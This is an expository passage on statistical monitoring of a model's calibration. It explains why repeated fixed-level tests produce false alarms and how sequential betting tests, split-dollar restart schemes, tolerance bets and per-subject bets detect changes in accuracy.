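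Repeating an ordinary test is a poor way to monitor calibration because false alarms accumulate. If an evaluator runs a 5% test on fresh answers every day, a perfectly calibrated model has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 days and will fail about 18 times a year on average. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that many common monitoring routines have this problem.

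The betting tests described earlier avoid this problem, because a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets against a calibrated model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often she checks the results. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed tests for forecasters based on this principle.

Suppose the model says 80% every time and the skeptic bets that the true rate is 65%. Each right answer multiplies her money by 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81, and each wrong one by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75. If accuracy is 50% from the start, as at the delivery company, she typically reaches $20 after about 17 graded answers.

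But if the model is calibrated for the first 1,000 answers and the mix changes only then, she has lost nearly all her money by the time the problem begins. She would need about 325 more answers to raise the alarm. Farran's solution is to divide the dollar among many bets, one starting at each answer. The bet that starts at answer t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of the dollar, and these shares add up to 1. If e is the factor by which answer t multiplies a bet, the total after that answer is

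new total = e × (old total + 1/(t(t + 1)))

A bet that begins at answer 1,000 starts with only about a millionth of a dollar, but it has not lost anything. With the skeptic's 65% bets, it would typically reach $20 in fewer than 100 answers.

Farran uses this scheme to monitor forecasts of numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, for changes in calibration, whether or not the model was calibrated to begin with. The monitor records where each actual value falls within the predicted distribution, and bets that new positions will differ from earlier ones. In simulations it detected changes about as often as the best standard methods, though much more slowly when a change affected only some of the inputs. A slow monitor can miss a change, because the new data gradually join the record they are compared with and the difference fades.

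A monitor for change is useful after a model has passed a tolerance test, since a small, steady error that the evaluator has already accepted doesn't trigger the alarm. But a model that had been overconfident by 20 points from the first day wouldn't trigger it either. To detect such a model, she could instead bet against the limit of her tolerance. If she accepts up to 5 points of overconfidence at 80%, she calculates the payoffs from 75% and 25% rather than 80% and 20%. A model within the tolerance then has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm.

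She can also split the dollar equally among bets on different subjects, so that good results in some subjects don't hide a failure in another. Valentin notes that the average of such bets remains valid even if the bets depend on one another. But a bet that starts with a tenth of the dollar has to grow 200-fold to reach $20 by itself.

Multiplying bets can make the test invalid when results arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the simple product is not valid for forecasts made several periods ahead, and that the available corrections can make the test much weaker. An evaluator may face the same problem if the model answers many related questions before anyone grades the first.

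An alarm doesn't identify what has gone wrong, so the evaluator grades more of the recent answers and compares each question type's share and success rate with those in the original test. She can reweight her old results if only the shares have changed, but she needs a new test if the success rates have changed.
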